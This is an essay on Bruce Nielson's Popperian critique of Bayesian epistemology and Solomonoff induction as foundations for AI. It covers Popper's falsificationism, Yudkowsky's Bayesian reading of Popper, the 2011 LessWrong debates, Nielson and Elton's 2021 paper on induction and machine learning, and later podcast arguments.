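# Bruce Nielson on Popper, Bayesian epistemology and the rationalist community

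## The background: Popper, Bayes and the rationalist community

Bruce Nielson is a podcaster and blogger who approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, through the philosophy of Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch. Nielson and Peter Johansen, in *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast with more than 120 episodes, look for connections among Deutsch's "four strands": quantum mechanics, Darwinian evolution, Popper's theory of knowledge and the theory of computation. Nielson's blog, Four Strands, has its name from the same list. In 2012 Deutsch published "Creative Blocks", an essay on how close anyone was to creating artificial intelligence. It sent Nielson back to school for a master's degree in the field, according to the description of the podcast's episode 58, *Deutsch's "Creative Blocks": A Decade Later*. The degree was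 in machine learning, at Georgia Tech, and Christian Transhumanism's *Critical Rationalism & Religion with Bruce Nielson and Peter Johansen* adds that Nielson is a lifelong Latter-day Saint and former Mormon blogger. (Michael Nielsen, who also writes about AI risk, is someone else.)

Nielson criticizes Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of degrees of probability, which a reasoner revises by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. This is roughly the shared philosophy of the rationalist community, the people and writings around LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from this community, and its members often state a P(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Nielson instead starts from critical rationalism, Popper's theory that knowledge grows when people guess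 solutions to problems and try to refute those guesses, which need no justification. If Popper was right, it is unclear what a P(doom) of 20% measures.

### Popper's method

Popper traced his theory to Vienna in 1919. He had just briefly been a Marxist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, and he knew the psychologist Alfred Adler personally. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled telling Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case at once, without having seen the child, and when he cited his "thousandfold experience", Popper replied that it had presumably now become thousand-and-one-fold.

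It bothered Popper that any case would fit Adler's theory. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save it. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared commit a crime, and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Adler's admirers saw this as the theory's great strength, but Popper came to think it was the weakness.

Physics looked different. Newton's theory of gravity had succeeded for two centuries, but it didn't fully explain Mercury's orbit. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the orbit was rotating by 38 arc-seconds a century (later revised to 43) more than the theory allowed. *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* retells this history on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations that had close ties to the rationalists. Einstein's conjecture, general relativity, accounted for Mercury's orbit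 exactly. It also implied something nobody had checked, that starlight passing close to the sun should bend, making stars near the sun seem to move slightly outward. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse, photograph them again at night, and compare the distances between them on the two plates.

Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If it had found none, Popper wrote, the theory would have been "simply refuted". He admitted in a footnote that this was a simplification. The older physics can also predict about half the shift if light consists of particles, so the size of the shift mattered too. In Popper's terms, Einstein's theory gained corroboration, which is a record of surviving severe tests and not a probability of truth. Popper and his friends were thrilled by the result, but he recalled that few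 of them would have said they believed the theory was true.

The logic behind this is short. Let T be a theory and E a prediction that follows from it.

- If T, then E. E is false. Therefore T is false.
- If T, then E. E is true. Therefore T is true.

The first argument is valid and the second is not, because E might be true for some other reason. Induction, or inferring a general law from observed cases, has the same flaw. Observing fifty million white swans does not entail that all swans are white, though a single black swan would contradict that claim.

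Real refutations are messier, because E never follows from a theory alone. In the nineteenth century Uranus, too, was in the wrong place by Newton's theory. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams blamed an unknown planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune. The failed prediction had proved only that Newton's theory and the list of known planets could not both be right. Arbital counts this against Popper, since his logic alone cannot distinguish the case of Uranus from that of Mercury. But Popper's account of 1919, a lecture he gave in 1953 and published in 1957, contains much of an answer. He objected there to repairs that let a theory escape refutation, whereas the Neptune repair exposed Newton's theory to a new test by predicting where astronomers would find a planet. Le Verrier also proposed a hidden planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found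 it.

### Bayes' theorem

Bayesians start from a piece of uncontroversial mathematics. Write P(H) for the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence E comes in, P(E|H) for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and ¬H for "not H". Then

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|¬H) × P(¬H)]

*An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2003) teaches the theorem with a medical problem. Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. The task is to work out how likely it is that a woman in this group who gets a positive result has cancer.

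Most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, and only about 15% get it right. In a group of 10,000 women, 100 would have cancer, and 80 of those would test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 would also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 women with positive results would have cancer, or about 7.8%. The formula, 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), gives the same figure.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. In a group where 10% of women had cancer, the same test result would mean about a 48% probability of cancer. Hospitals can find the prior for mammograms by counting cases, but nobody can count universes to find out how often general relativity holds. In a mock interview in the essay, Yudkowsky jokes about this by having someone reply "Never ask that question" when asked where priors originally come from.

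### Yudkowsky's claim about Popper

In the same essay Yudkowsky calls Popper's falsificationism "the old philosophy that the Bayesian revolution is currently dethroning". He also treats it as a special case of Bayesianism.

A Bayesian updates by multiplying the prior odds on a theory by the likelihood ratio, P(E|H) divided by P(E|¬H). Suppose a theory gives some event a probability of 0.0001%, the alternatives give it 1%, and it happens. The ratio is 1 to 10,000, and someone who was 99% sure of the theory should drop to about 1%. A successful prediction rarely shifts the odds that much. A theory can give an event a probability of at most 1, so if its rivals gave the event even odds, the ratio is at most 2 to 1. Failures therefore usually count for much more than successes, which makes Popper's asymmetry a matter of degree.

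Falsifiability also follows from Bayes' theorem. If seeing E would raise the probability of a theory, then failing to see E must lower it. A psychological theory that fits a man trying to drown a child and a man trying to save one equally well gains no support from either case.

Yudkowsky then disagrees with Popper on two points, arguing that confirmation is real, though weaker than falsification, and that falsification is itself probabilistic. His account works fairly well as a derivation of Popper's practical advice, but it starts from a premise Popper rejected, because Popper held that evidence cannot make a universal theory even probable. Yudkowsky has shown that a Bayesian can behave like a Popperian, but not that Popper's theory of knowledge was Bayesian.

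### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a kind of answer to the problem of the missing priors. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue between an enthusiast and a sceptical computer scientist, presents it as the gold standard for prediction. Here "induction" means forecasting the next item in a sequence.

The reasoner records everything it has observed as one string of data and considers every computer program that assigns probabilities to what comes next. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. The reasoner updates these weights by Bayes' theorem as each new item arrives, and predicts by averaging the programs' probabilities according to their weights. After 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, a short program that keeps adding the last two numbers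 far outweighs a long one that does so only as far as 29 and then changes its rule, so 47 is the most probable next number.

Over an infinite run, Solomonoff induction errs by only a bounded amount more than the best computable predictor. But no computer can run it, because that would mean working through all programs. Its priors also depend on the choice of programming language, which changes the programs' lengths. The sceptic in Arbital's dialogue asks whether Solomonoff induction fixes the probability that Canada will invade the United States. The enthusiast replies that it does in principle, up to the choice of language, but that it gives no firm recipe for approximating the figure with a human brain. Someone who wants a number for a one-off event therefore still has to get it some other way.

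### Content and probability

Popper and the Bayesians also seem to want opposite things from a theory. Suppose someone predicts the roll of a die. "It will be a six" has a probability of 1/6, and "it will be even" has a probability of 1/2. The first statement rules out five outcomes and the second only three, so the first has more content in Popper's sense and is less probable for the same reason. A statement can never be more probable than one it entails. Popper wrote, "The more a theory forbids, the better it is." A scientist who followed that rule would keep moving towards less probable theories, while one who wanted only high probability would do best to assert almost nothing.

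Bayesians have a reply that removes some of the conflict. An example on Arbital has Aristotle and Galileo timing a ball dropped from the Tower of Pisa with a watch that shows whole seconds. Aristotle spreads his bets evenly over five readings, at 20% each, while Galileo puts 90% on "3". The watch shows 3, so the odds shift toward Galileo's theory by a factor of 4.5. A theory therefore gains more from a bold prediction than from a cautious one when the prediction comes true. The die example also compares "six" with "even", a weaker statement that it implies. Newton's and Einstein's theories instead contradict each other, so the one with greater content need not be less probable. But the reply does not answer Popper's main point. However well "six" does, "even" remains at least as probable, so scientists who prefer the stronger theory cannot be seeking probability alone.

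### The arguments of 2011

Popperians took all this to LessWrong in 2011, in several long and often bad-tempered threads. The most persistent of them posted as "curi". That April, in *Bayesian Epistemology vs Popper*, curi complained that Yudkowsky had misdescribed Popper, whom the Bayesians were supposed to be dethroning. Popper was a fallibilist, meaning he held that any idea may be mistaken, including the idea that an observation has refuted a theory. The complaint is fair, though a phrase like "simply refuted" does invite the misreading.

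Curi's best point was to ask how evidence that supports a theory differs from evidence that is merely consistent with it. Yudkowsky's essay had already given an answer, using an imaginary mammogram that comes back positive for 80% of women with cancer and 80% of women without it. A positive result is consistent with cancer but doesn't support it, because evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. This answer works for cancer, but it is much shakier for a universal theory in fundamental physics, where "when it is false" covers every alternative that anyone might ever think of. Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that "we can't range over all possible alternative explanations".

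In another thread, *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, one Popperian objected that Solomonoff induction finds compact descriptions of data whether or not they explain anything. A Bayesian answered that talk of good explanations is little help until somebody can specify what makes one good, ideally in a form that an AI could use. The Popperians proposed Deutsch's criterion, that a good explanation is hard to change while still solving its problem, but nobody in the thread could turn it into a procedure.

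The same demand led to the best point on the Bayesian side. *Popperian Decision making*, also from April 2011, set out a method for acting without justification: propose ideas, criticise them, discard any that draws a criticism, and act on the one left. If several survive, you reject them all for failing to explain what is wrong with their rivals, then try something less ambitious. A commenter replied that everything important was hidden in a black box marked "criticize the idea". The result depends on the standards of criticism, which the method does not supply. Suppose one program objects to any idea that does not contain exactly five letter e's, and another objects to any idea not printed on blue paper. Together they could follow the method faithfully, and they would settle on the first idea on blue paper with five e's.

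That post also argued that probabilities themselves need justifying. If a theory is 99.999% likely, how likely is it that this figure is correct, and how likely is it that the second figure is correct? A commenter answered that a program which assigns 0.87 to a claim can be certain that it assigns 0.87. This stops the regress, but only by making the number a fact about the program, which doesn't explain why anyone else should adopt it.

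The post's author, who ran a website called Fallible Ideas, granted that a Popperian AI would need ways to generate conjectures, generate criticisms and evaluate them, and admitted not knowing how to code parts of this. The Bayesians' ideal could not run on any computer. One commenter in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* discussed both problems and was not convinced by either side.

Nielson joined this quarrel years after it began. In *Interesting Article*, a message to the Fallible Ideas discussion group, Nielson (2018) reported having recently got into AI after realising that it was "the ultimate example of Popper's theories". Nielson hoped to understand how creativity makes conjectures, which the Popperians of 2011 had not worked out. Nielson's 2021 paper against induction as the basis of AI grew out of the same interest.

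## 2018 to 2023: the case against induction as the basis of AI

In September 2018, Nielson told the Fallible Ideas group that AI was the ultimate example of Popper's theories, but did not mean the AI that most researchers were building. Later that day, Nielson called deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, "CLEARLY the wrong path to AGI". Nielson wanted to collect the AI papers that happened to match Popper's theories, and had found promising material in an old textbook by Winston, a researcher who probably knew nothing about Popper.

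An anonymous member replied that almost nobody was working on a Popperian AI. The member said that even "evolutionary" programs, which vary candidate solutions and keep the best, did not qualify, because a human writes the scoring rule and the program has little or no power to change it. In a mind, the member argued, criticisms are themselves ideas, and any of them may be mistaken. The thread turned into a quarrel about manners before Nielson had answered. The member's objection was a good one, and it applies to much of what Nielson wrote three years later.

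### Two kinds of induction

Nielson wrote *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) with Daniel Elton, who had already tried to apply Deutsch's idea of good explanations to AI. They start by asking whether Popper was wrong to claim he had refuted induction, since machine learning works and textbooks teach it as induction from data.

They answer that "induction" covers two different things. "Baconian induction", after Francis Bacon, would reason from observed cases to a universal law and leave the scientist certain of that law, or at least justified in believing it. This is the kind Popper rejected, and their verdict on it is "Doesn't exist". "Statistical induction" uses a random sample to estimate how common something is. It exists, but offers no certainty or justification, and it produces useful rules of thumb rather than explanations.

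The example of swans shows the limits of the second kind. A sixteenth-century European could have drawn a seemingly flawless random sample of swans and found that 100% were white, because the black ones lived in Australia. More sampling in Europe would not have exposed the mistake. The sampler needed a theory that location might matter, which the sample could not supply. In Deutsch's term, statistical models lack "reach" beyond the domain the sample came from.

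This removes the contradiction mostly by definition, as Nielson later admitted. It leaves open what a learning machine is doing, if not Baconian induction.

### Campbell's theory and the five steps

For that, Nielson and Elton turn to Donald Campbell, an American psychologist. Campbell's evolutionary epistemology, which they call universal Darwinism, holds that all gains in knowledge come from variation and selection. Popper endorsed it. Nielson and Elton present it as looser than biological evolution, because the variants need not be random or inherit anything from earlier ones. Campbell's example was a paramecium, a single-celled organism. When something blocks its path, it tries other directions until one is open, then keeps going that way until it is blocked again.

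They put the theory as a procedure:

1. Start with a problem.
2. Guess one or more solutions.
3. Measure how well they solve the problem.
4. Over time, keep the better ones.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the problem is sufficiently solved or the solutions stop improving.

The words "over time" allow for methods that sometimes accept a worse solution on the way to a better one. A lot of AI fits the description, including route-finding programs, which compare paths, and game-playing programs, which try moves and score the resulting positions.

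Deep learning is the harder case. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss at the current weights, moves the weights slightly downhill, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Nielson and Elton treat each new set of weights as a variant. In a second, outer loop, someone tries different hyperparameters (settings such as step size) and starts the training again. On this reading, deep learning is two nested searches, which matches Campbell's picture of one selection process driving another.

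The outer loop fits the theory well, but the inner one fits only because the definition is loose. Gradient descent calculates a direction and moves that way, whereas the paramecium tries several directions and keeps whichever works. Campbell wrote of "blind" variation, but Nielson and Elton dropped the adjective because they thought it misled people. The 2018 objection that an engineer chooses the loss function and the network cannot criticise it also still applies.

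### Looking for an exception

Campbell's claim covers all knowledge, so a single program that learns without variation and selection would refute it. Nielson and Elton offer two such programs. One is the naive Bayes classifier, which learns frequencies by counting. To decide whether an email is spam, it multiplies the overall frequency of spam by how often each word in the email appears in spam, does the same for legitimate mail, and compares the results.

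The other is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A programmer can do this by gradient descent, but can also solve for the best line directly with the "normal equations":

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs, y the outputs, and β the coefficients of the line. This calculation gives the line that gradient descent would gradually approach, but without trying out and discarding candidates. Programmers tend to prefer gradient descent because the direct calculation quickly comes to need too much computation as problems grow. Nielson and Elton infer that one advantage of variation and selection is tractability, and that Campbell "may be incorrect" to treat variation and selection as the only source of knowledge.

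They add that naive Bayes performs badly. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its error rate is near 20%, against 0.21% for a recent deep learning model. That is a good reason to use deep learning, but it doesn't defend Campbell's position. Random guessing among ten digits would be wrong 90% of the time, so a program with a 20% error rate has learned a good deal.

### Masrani's critique

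Vaden Masrani, a critical rationalist who works in machine learning, agreed to a friendly public debate with Nielson about the paper. Much of Masrani's argument concerns the word "reason". Nielson and Elton had written that logic never allows anyone to "reason from a specific statement to a universal statement". In *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Masrani replies that this confuses reasoning with logical entailment, in which the truth of some statements guarantees the truth of another. Observations of some swans never entail a law about all swans. Masrani says that this is the whole problem of induction, and that people can still guess the law. He also considers it perfectly reasonable to say that Susan will be late for work today because she has been late before.

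The correction is fair, but the Susan example leaves more room for Bayesianism than it seems to. If her past lateness is a good reason to expect her to be late again, a Bayesian will want to know how good a reason it is, and has a theory for calculating that as a number.

Masrani also points out that Popper had already dealt with learning machines in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. Popper imagined balls of different metals and colours rolling out of a pipe, in a universe whose operator can give it laws, such as that steel balls always come in threes, or that 40 out of every 100 steel balls are yellow. A machine with detectors and counters could find such regularities and so "learn from experience". But it would succeed only because its builders had designed the world to suit it, and nobody can use induction to find out whether the conditions for using induction hold. For Masrani, the people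 who choose the dataset play the builders' role in machine learning. This answers the original puzzle better than two definitions of "induction" do, because it explains why the machines work and why they should fail when the conditions do not hold, as with the European swan sample.

The harshest criticism is of the five steps. Nobody can program "Start with a problem" in Python. Masrani asks whether a program that did implement the procedure would differ from the algorithms that the procedure supposedly generalises. If not, the procedure is a metaphor. Masrani then makes naive Bayes, the paper's own counterexample, fit the steps too. To classify an image of a digit, the program scores each of the ten digits in turn and keeps the one with the highest score. If that counts as variation and selection, it is hard to see what would not. The paper also defines "knowledge-creation" as the improvement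 of variants by this process, so its claim that the process creates knowledge is circular.

Nielson replied in 2023 that Masrani had mistaken the theory for Nielson's own. Nielson said the paper's main purpose was to introduce Campbell to computer scientists and to test Campbell's claim by looking for counterexamples, as a good Popperian should. He added that nobody can program "the class of search algorithms" either, but that the class is still worth discussing. He granted that naive Bayes was a poor example and relied on the normal equations instead.

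Nielson may have given up naive Bayes as a counterexample too easily. Masrani's loop over the ten digits describes how the program uses its knowledge. The program acquired that knowledge earlier by counting, which involves no rival candidates. The normal equations are an even clearer counterexample, though a defender of Campbell could say that mathematicians found them by trial and error, or that an analyst tried other models before settling on a straight line. Nielson and Elton, drawing on the statistician Andrew Gelman, argue similarly that successful Bayesian updating always takes place within a larger process of trial and error in which people build and revise models. If a defender can always point to selection in the wider process around an algorithm, no algorithm can refute Campbell's theory.

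The reply is also only half right about the paper. Nielson described the five steps in 2023 as a strengthened version of Campbell's theory "that we still think is wrong". The paper does doubt that variation and selection are the only source of knowledge. But it concludes that "Universal Darwinism provides a stronger and more general foundation" for understanding intelligent algorithms than induction does, and its abstract makes a similar recommendation. It is consistent to reject Campbell's universal claim and still think his theory is the best framework available, as the paper argues, so a reader is unlikely to have taken the paper for a refutation.

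Elton was much more contrite, agreeing "100%" with Masrani's criticisms and admitting that they had rushed the paper out. Elton also explained that the paper grew out of dissatisfaction with "agent foundations", an approach to AI safety that, Elton said, treats every intelligent system as an approximation of AIXI. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its possible actions and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Elton called this framework dominant in AI safety and wanted an alternative that would combine Popper and Bayes, but said the five steps were still "too 'meta' to say anything interesting".

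### The two "fatal" objections

The paper's case against Solomonoff induction is therefore central to the project but takes up only a few lines. Nielson and Elton name two "particularly fatal" problems concerning the prior, the "grain of truth" and "old evidence", and leave the details for future work.

A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives the true hypothesis a probability above zero. If P(H) = 0, then the posterior probability, P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E), is also 0, whatever the evidence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) therefore conclude in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that every possible hypothesis needs a prior above zero.

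This rule is easy to break by accident. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) uses the hypothesis that all ravens are black as an example. Suppose a reasoner starts by treating every proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then sees n ravens, all black. The probability that the next raven is black is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the probability that all N ravens in the population are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1). So after seeing 1,000 black ravens from a population of a million, the reasoner is 99.9% sure that the next one is black but only 0.1% sure that they all are. If the population is infinite, the probability that all ravens are black starts at zero and stays there, which is what Popper held about universal theories in general.

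Hutter repairs this by giving "all ravens are black" half of the prior probability and spreading the rest evenly. After 1,000 black ravens, the law is 99.9% probable. But the reasoner has to think of the law beforehand to know where to put the weight. Solomonoff's prior avoids this by giving some weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

That still leaves a gap, because AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments. If one AIXI plays a game against another, each faces an opponent outside the environments it considers. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) thought a satisfactory solution to this problem would deserve a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award.

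The second objection involves Mercury again. Once a reasoner is certain of some evidence e, P(e) = 1, and so P(e|h) = 1 as well. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e) = P(h)

and e can no longer support anything. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. Yet the fact that the theory explained the orbit was surely a point in its favour, as Demski, in *Problem of Old Evidence*, observes. A Bayesian might ask instead how probable the theory would have been if nobody had measured the orbit, but it is unclear how anyone would work that out. Popper's account has less trouble here, because it can treat the orbit as the problem that the new theory had to solve.

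Hutter argues that Solomonoff's prior deals with this too. The prior of a theory depends only on the length of its shortest program, so it doesn't matter what anyone already knows. If a theorist cheats by writing the data into the theory, the program gets longer and the prior gets lower. New theories aren't a problem either, since the prior included general relativity from the beginning.

This works for the imaginary machine, but Einstein had no such list. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, offers an account closer to what happened. Einstein learned in 1915 that general relativity implies Mercury's orbit, and learning this could raise the theory's probability. This account requires giving up the standard assumption that a rational person already knows all the logical consequences of every hypothesis.

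"Fatal" is therefore too strong a word for what the two objections do to Solomonoff induction as an ideal, the version of Bayesianism best equipped to answer them. They are much more serious for reasoners who cannot list every hypothesis in advance, which includes every real person and computer. Hutter's 2009 paper lists both the zero prior and old evidence as worth more investigation, and acknowledges that the existing arguments would probably not convince the scientific world.

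### Critics inside the rationalist community

Rationalists already knew of the problems that Nielson and Elton raised. Besides Hutter, the pair's source for them was *Embedded agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who both write for the rationalist community. LessWrong's page on the *problem of old evidence* expresses doubt that simplicity priors solve it when the uncertainty is about logic. It gives the example of a forecasting site, such as Manifold Markets, that awarded points for predicting things that had already happened. Newcomers could claim that they would have got everything right, and overtake people who had risked points at the time. A Solomonoff inductor would penalise a program that cheated like this for its length, but nobody can measure the equivalent of program length for a person.

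Richard Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), also a LessWrong post, anticipated Elton's complaint about AI safety. Ngo argues against the view that Bayesianism defines the ideal of rationality, which other reasoners can only approximate, but does not dispute Bayesian statistics. To avoid the grain of truth problem, an ideal Bayesian must consider and simulate every way the universe could be. Ngo compares such a reasoner to a gigantic lookup table containing the best response to every possible input, which would behave perfectly but teach us little about thinking if we studied it.

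Some commenters defended the Bayesian ideal. One compared it to the Carnot engine, which nobody can build but which gives engineers a target because it sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Another had worked on a large company's spelling checker and realised that its tangled code amounted to multiplying a prior by the evidence. Two exponents that should have been equal were not, and the commenter found that the team had been testing the program partly on its own training data. The Bayesian ideal helped find this mistake, but the problem was a well-defined statistical one with plenty of data, and Ngo did not object to using Bayesian methods on such problems.

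### Solomonoff induction in 2026

Interest in Solomonoff induction has since revived because some researchers hope it will help explain why deep learning works. Some research has found that neural networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, which looks a little like Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is sceptical, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) bases much of its case on an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963.

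For any computable predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, a computer can generate a sequence that the predictor will never learn. At each step, the computer runs the predictor and outputs a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than 50%. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For a Bayesian, this brings back the grain of truth problem, because any prior that a computer can use must give some computable sequence a probability of zero.

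Defenders usually reply that real systems can approximate Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg answers that with a suitable choice of programming language, *any* computable method counts as an approximation, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, the one property that made the ideal attractive. The only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether all the math was needed to reach it.

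This is a stronger argument against Solomonoff induction as a foundation for AI than anything in the 2021 paper, but it does not support the paper's alternative. Sterkenburg concludes that every real learning method depends on assumptions that suit some situations and not others. That includes a program that works by variation and selection, because something has to determine which variants it tries and how it scores them.

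Nielson and Elton had promised a fuller argument of their own. Their reference list includes it as forthcoming, under the title "Bayesian epistemology and solomonoff induction are bad foundations for understanding intelligence", and misspells Nielson's name as "Nielsen". It does not seem to have appeared.

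## 2023 to 2026: evidence, probability and how far Nielson disagrees with Bayesians

Nielson instead made the argument on the podcast, often against other critical rationalists. He calls those who gather on X "CritRats" and thinks they have drifted from what Popper meant. In their description of episode 138, Nielson and Johansen attribute some of the drift to Deutsch's reinterpretation of Popper. Nielson has also called it a mistake for CritRats to say that they don't believe in beliefs, though he later softened that criticism somewhat.

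### The language of support

Some critical rationalists hold that evidence never supports a theory and can only refute it or fail to refute it. Nielson had begun to object to this by March 2022. He had been collecting "problems of refutation" that philosophers hold against Popper, until a chance encounter with the Popper scholar Danny Frederick convinced him that they were pseudo-problems. Popper used "refutation", "falsification" and even "theory" in unusual senses, so both his fans and his opponents misread him. Nielson wrote ten blog posts on the subject, which appear in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The Theory of Anything*. The fifth is titled "There is Nothing Wrong with the Language of Support".

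Episode 61, *A Critical Rationalist Defense of Corroboration* (July 2023), covers the same theme for more than three hours. Its description raises the questions of whether a theory can "NEVER be supported with evidence in any sense at all" and whether Bayesians and inductivists are "really wrong about EVERYTHING", and the capitals suggest that the answer to both is no.

A critical rationalist can say that evidence "supports" a theory without giving the theory any probability of being true. Suppose a car won't start, and the owner suspects either a flat battery or an empty tank. A flat battery would also stop the headlights from working, but an empty tank wouldn't. The owner tries the headlights, and they don't come on. Most people would say that this supports the battery theory. A Popperian can say so too, meaning that the theory passed a test its rival failed.

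Masrani makes a sharper distinction. According to a table in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, Bayesians use "highly corroborated" for the theory that the evidence supports best, while scientists use it for a theory that has resisted repeated attempts at falsification. The title of Nielson's post suggests that he would let people describe the scientists' meaning in the Bayesians' words.

But "support" usually also implies a reason to rely on something, and corroboration only describes the past. An engineer who uses a well-tested formula to design a bridge cares whether the bridge will stand next year. Norton, an inductivist, argues in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that scientists do not defend their work in Popper's way when it is attacked. The US National Academy of Sciences argued at length from the evidence to the theory when it answered sceptics about evolution,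 and so did the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in its own field.

### Popper's ratchet

In an April 2024 episode, Nielson introduced "Popper's ratchet", the rule that a scientist may repair a theory only by making it more testable.

Suppose someone claims that a bus arrives at 8:00, and it arrives at 8:10. The ratchet forbids repairing the claim by saying that the bus comes "around eight", because almost any arrival time would fit that. It allows the repair that the bus now stops at a new school, so it will be ten minutes late in term time and punctual in the holidays. This repair exposes the theory to more tests, because anyone can check whether the bus is on time in the holidays or whether it stops at the school.

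A Bayesian has some reason to dislike "around eight" too, because vague predictions gain less support when they come true. But it is still more likely to be true than the school theory, because it holds in nearly every case where that theory does and in many others. Someone who wanted only to avoid error would therefore fall back on it. Nielson's rule forbids this even when the vaguer claim is more probable.

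Two weeks later, in episode 83, Nielson called this choice a "second axis". He and Johansen describe it as a decision to make theories bold and risky by maximising their empirical content. Ordinary "folk epistemology" lacks this axis, and Nielson claims that critical rationalism collapses back into folk epistemology without it. This is a good account of what Popper added, but Bayesians may not have to do without the second axis. They can value informative theories as well as probable ones, and weigh both when deciding what to investigate. The value they put on information would not come from Bayes' theorem, however, so Nielson would be right that the theorem alone does not describe good science.

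Nielson has used the ratchet mostly against other Popperians. In episode 92 he complained of a "Crit Rat Loophole", which lets people declare any theory they like a "best theory" after very little criticism. He partly blamed Popper, who had tried to explain how to criticise philosophical theories, which by definition no observation can refute, and in Nielson's view had wrongly rejected determinism in the process. In episode 93 Nielson proposed "checkability", a generalisation of testability that would extend the ratchet to philosophy. He also condemned "vague-manning", or making one's own theory vaguer to protect it, as "worse than dogmatism".

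The ratchet partly answers the LessWrong commenter who objected in 2011 that Popperians hid everything important in a box marked "criticize the idea", because it is at least one definite standard of criticism. People can use it to decide which repairs to refuse, but not which of two equally testable ideas to try first.

### Ivan Phillips and the Popper–Miller argument

Ivan Phillips, a Bayesian with a doctorate in physics who wrote a book on rationality education, appeared on the podcast for nearly three hours in July 2024. He knows Popper's work well and admires it. He argued that Bayesian epistemology is the correct way to reason, and that Popper misunderstood how to apply probability to inference, partly because the theory was less developed in his day. In his description, Nielson wrote that Phillips gave "by far the best explanations for Bayesianism that I've ever seen". They did not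 convince Nielson to become a Bayesian, though he did not say there what was missing.

The strongest formal argument on the Popperian side is Popper and Miller's *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), which is a good test case for whether Popper misunderstood probability. Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years, and he and Miller wrote that this one "strikes us both as pretty". Masrani has published a rewrite of the proof, but nothing in Nielson's posts or episode descriptions shows him relying on it.

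The argument measures the support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h by the rise in its probability:

s(h, e) = P(h|e) − P(h)

Someone rolls a die out of sight. Let h be "it is a six" and e be "it is even". Learning e raises the probability of h from 1/6 to 1/3, so the support is 1/6. Now h is logically equivalent to two statements taken together, "h or e" and "h or not e", and the support for h is always the sum of the support for each:

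| Statement | Rolls that make it true | Probability before | Probability after "even" | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| h or e | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| h or not e | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

"h or e" follows from e by logic alone, so it is no surprise that it becomes certain. "h or not e" amounts to "if it is even, it is a six". This is exactly what someone who knows e would have to add in order to deduce h, and it has no consequences in common with e apart from empty truths. Popper and Miller therefore treat it as the part of h that goes beyond the evidence. Its support is

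s(h or not e, e) = −(1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e))

which is negative unless e was already certain or makes h certain. So evidence always counts *against* the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond it. If induction means that evidence makes such a part more probable, then there is no induction, even when the probability of the whole hypothesis rises.

The algebra is correct, and the disagreement is about what the two parts mean. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* reports Townsend's objection to one popular version of the argument that treats support for "h or e" as purely deductive support for h. Suppose h is "the die shows a three" and e is "the roll is even". Learning e refutes h but raises the probability of "h or e" from 2/3 to 1, so h would receive deductive support of 1/3 from evidence that refutes it. Popper and Miller never explicitly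 equated the two kinds of support, so the objection does not settle the matter.

The main Bayesian reply is that nobody has to split h in this way. "Six" is also equivalent to "even" together with "more than four". The probability of "more than four" is 1/3 both before and after the evidence, so on this split the evidence doesn't lower the probability of the extra part. Popper and Miller could answer that "more than four" still overlaps with "even", because both imply that the roll is neither a one nor a three. But it is hard to see why a statement must share *no* consequences with the evidence to count as going beyond it.

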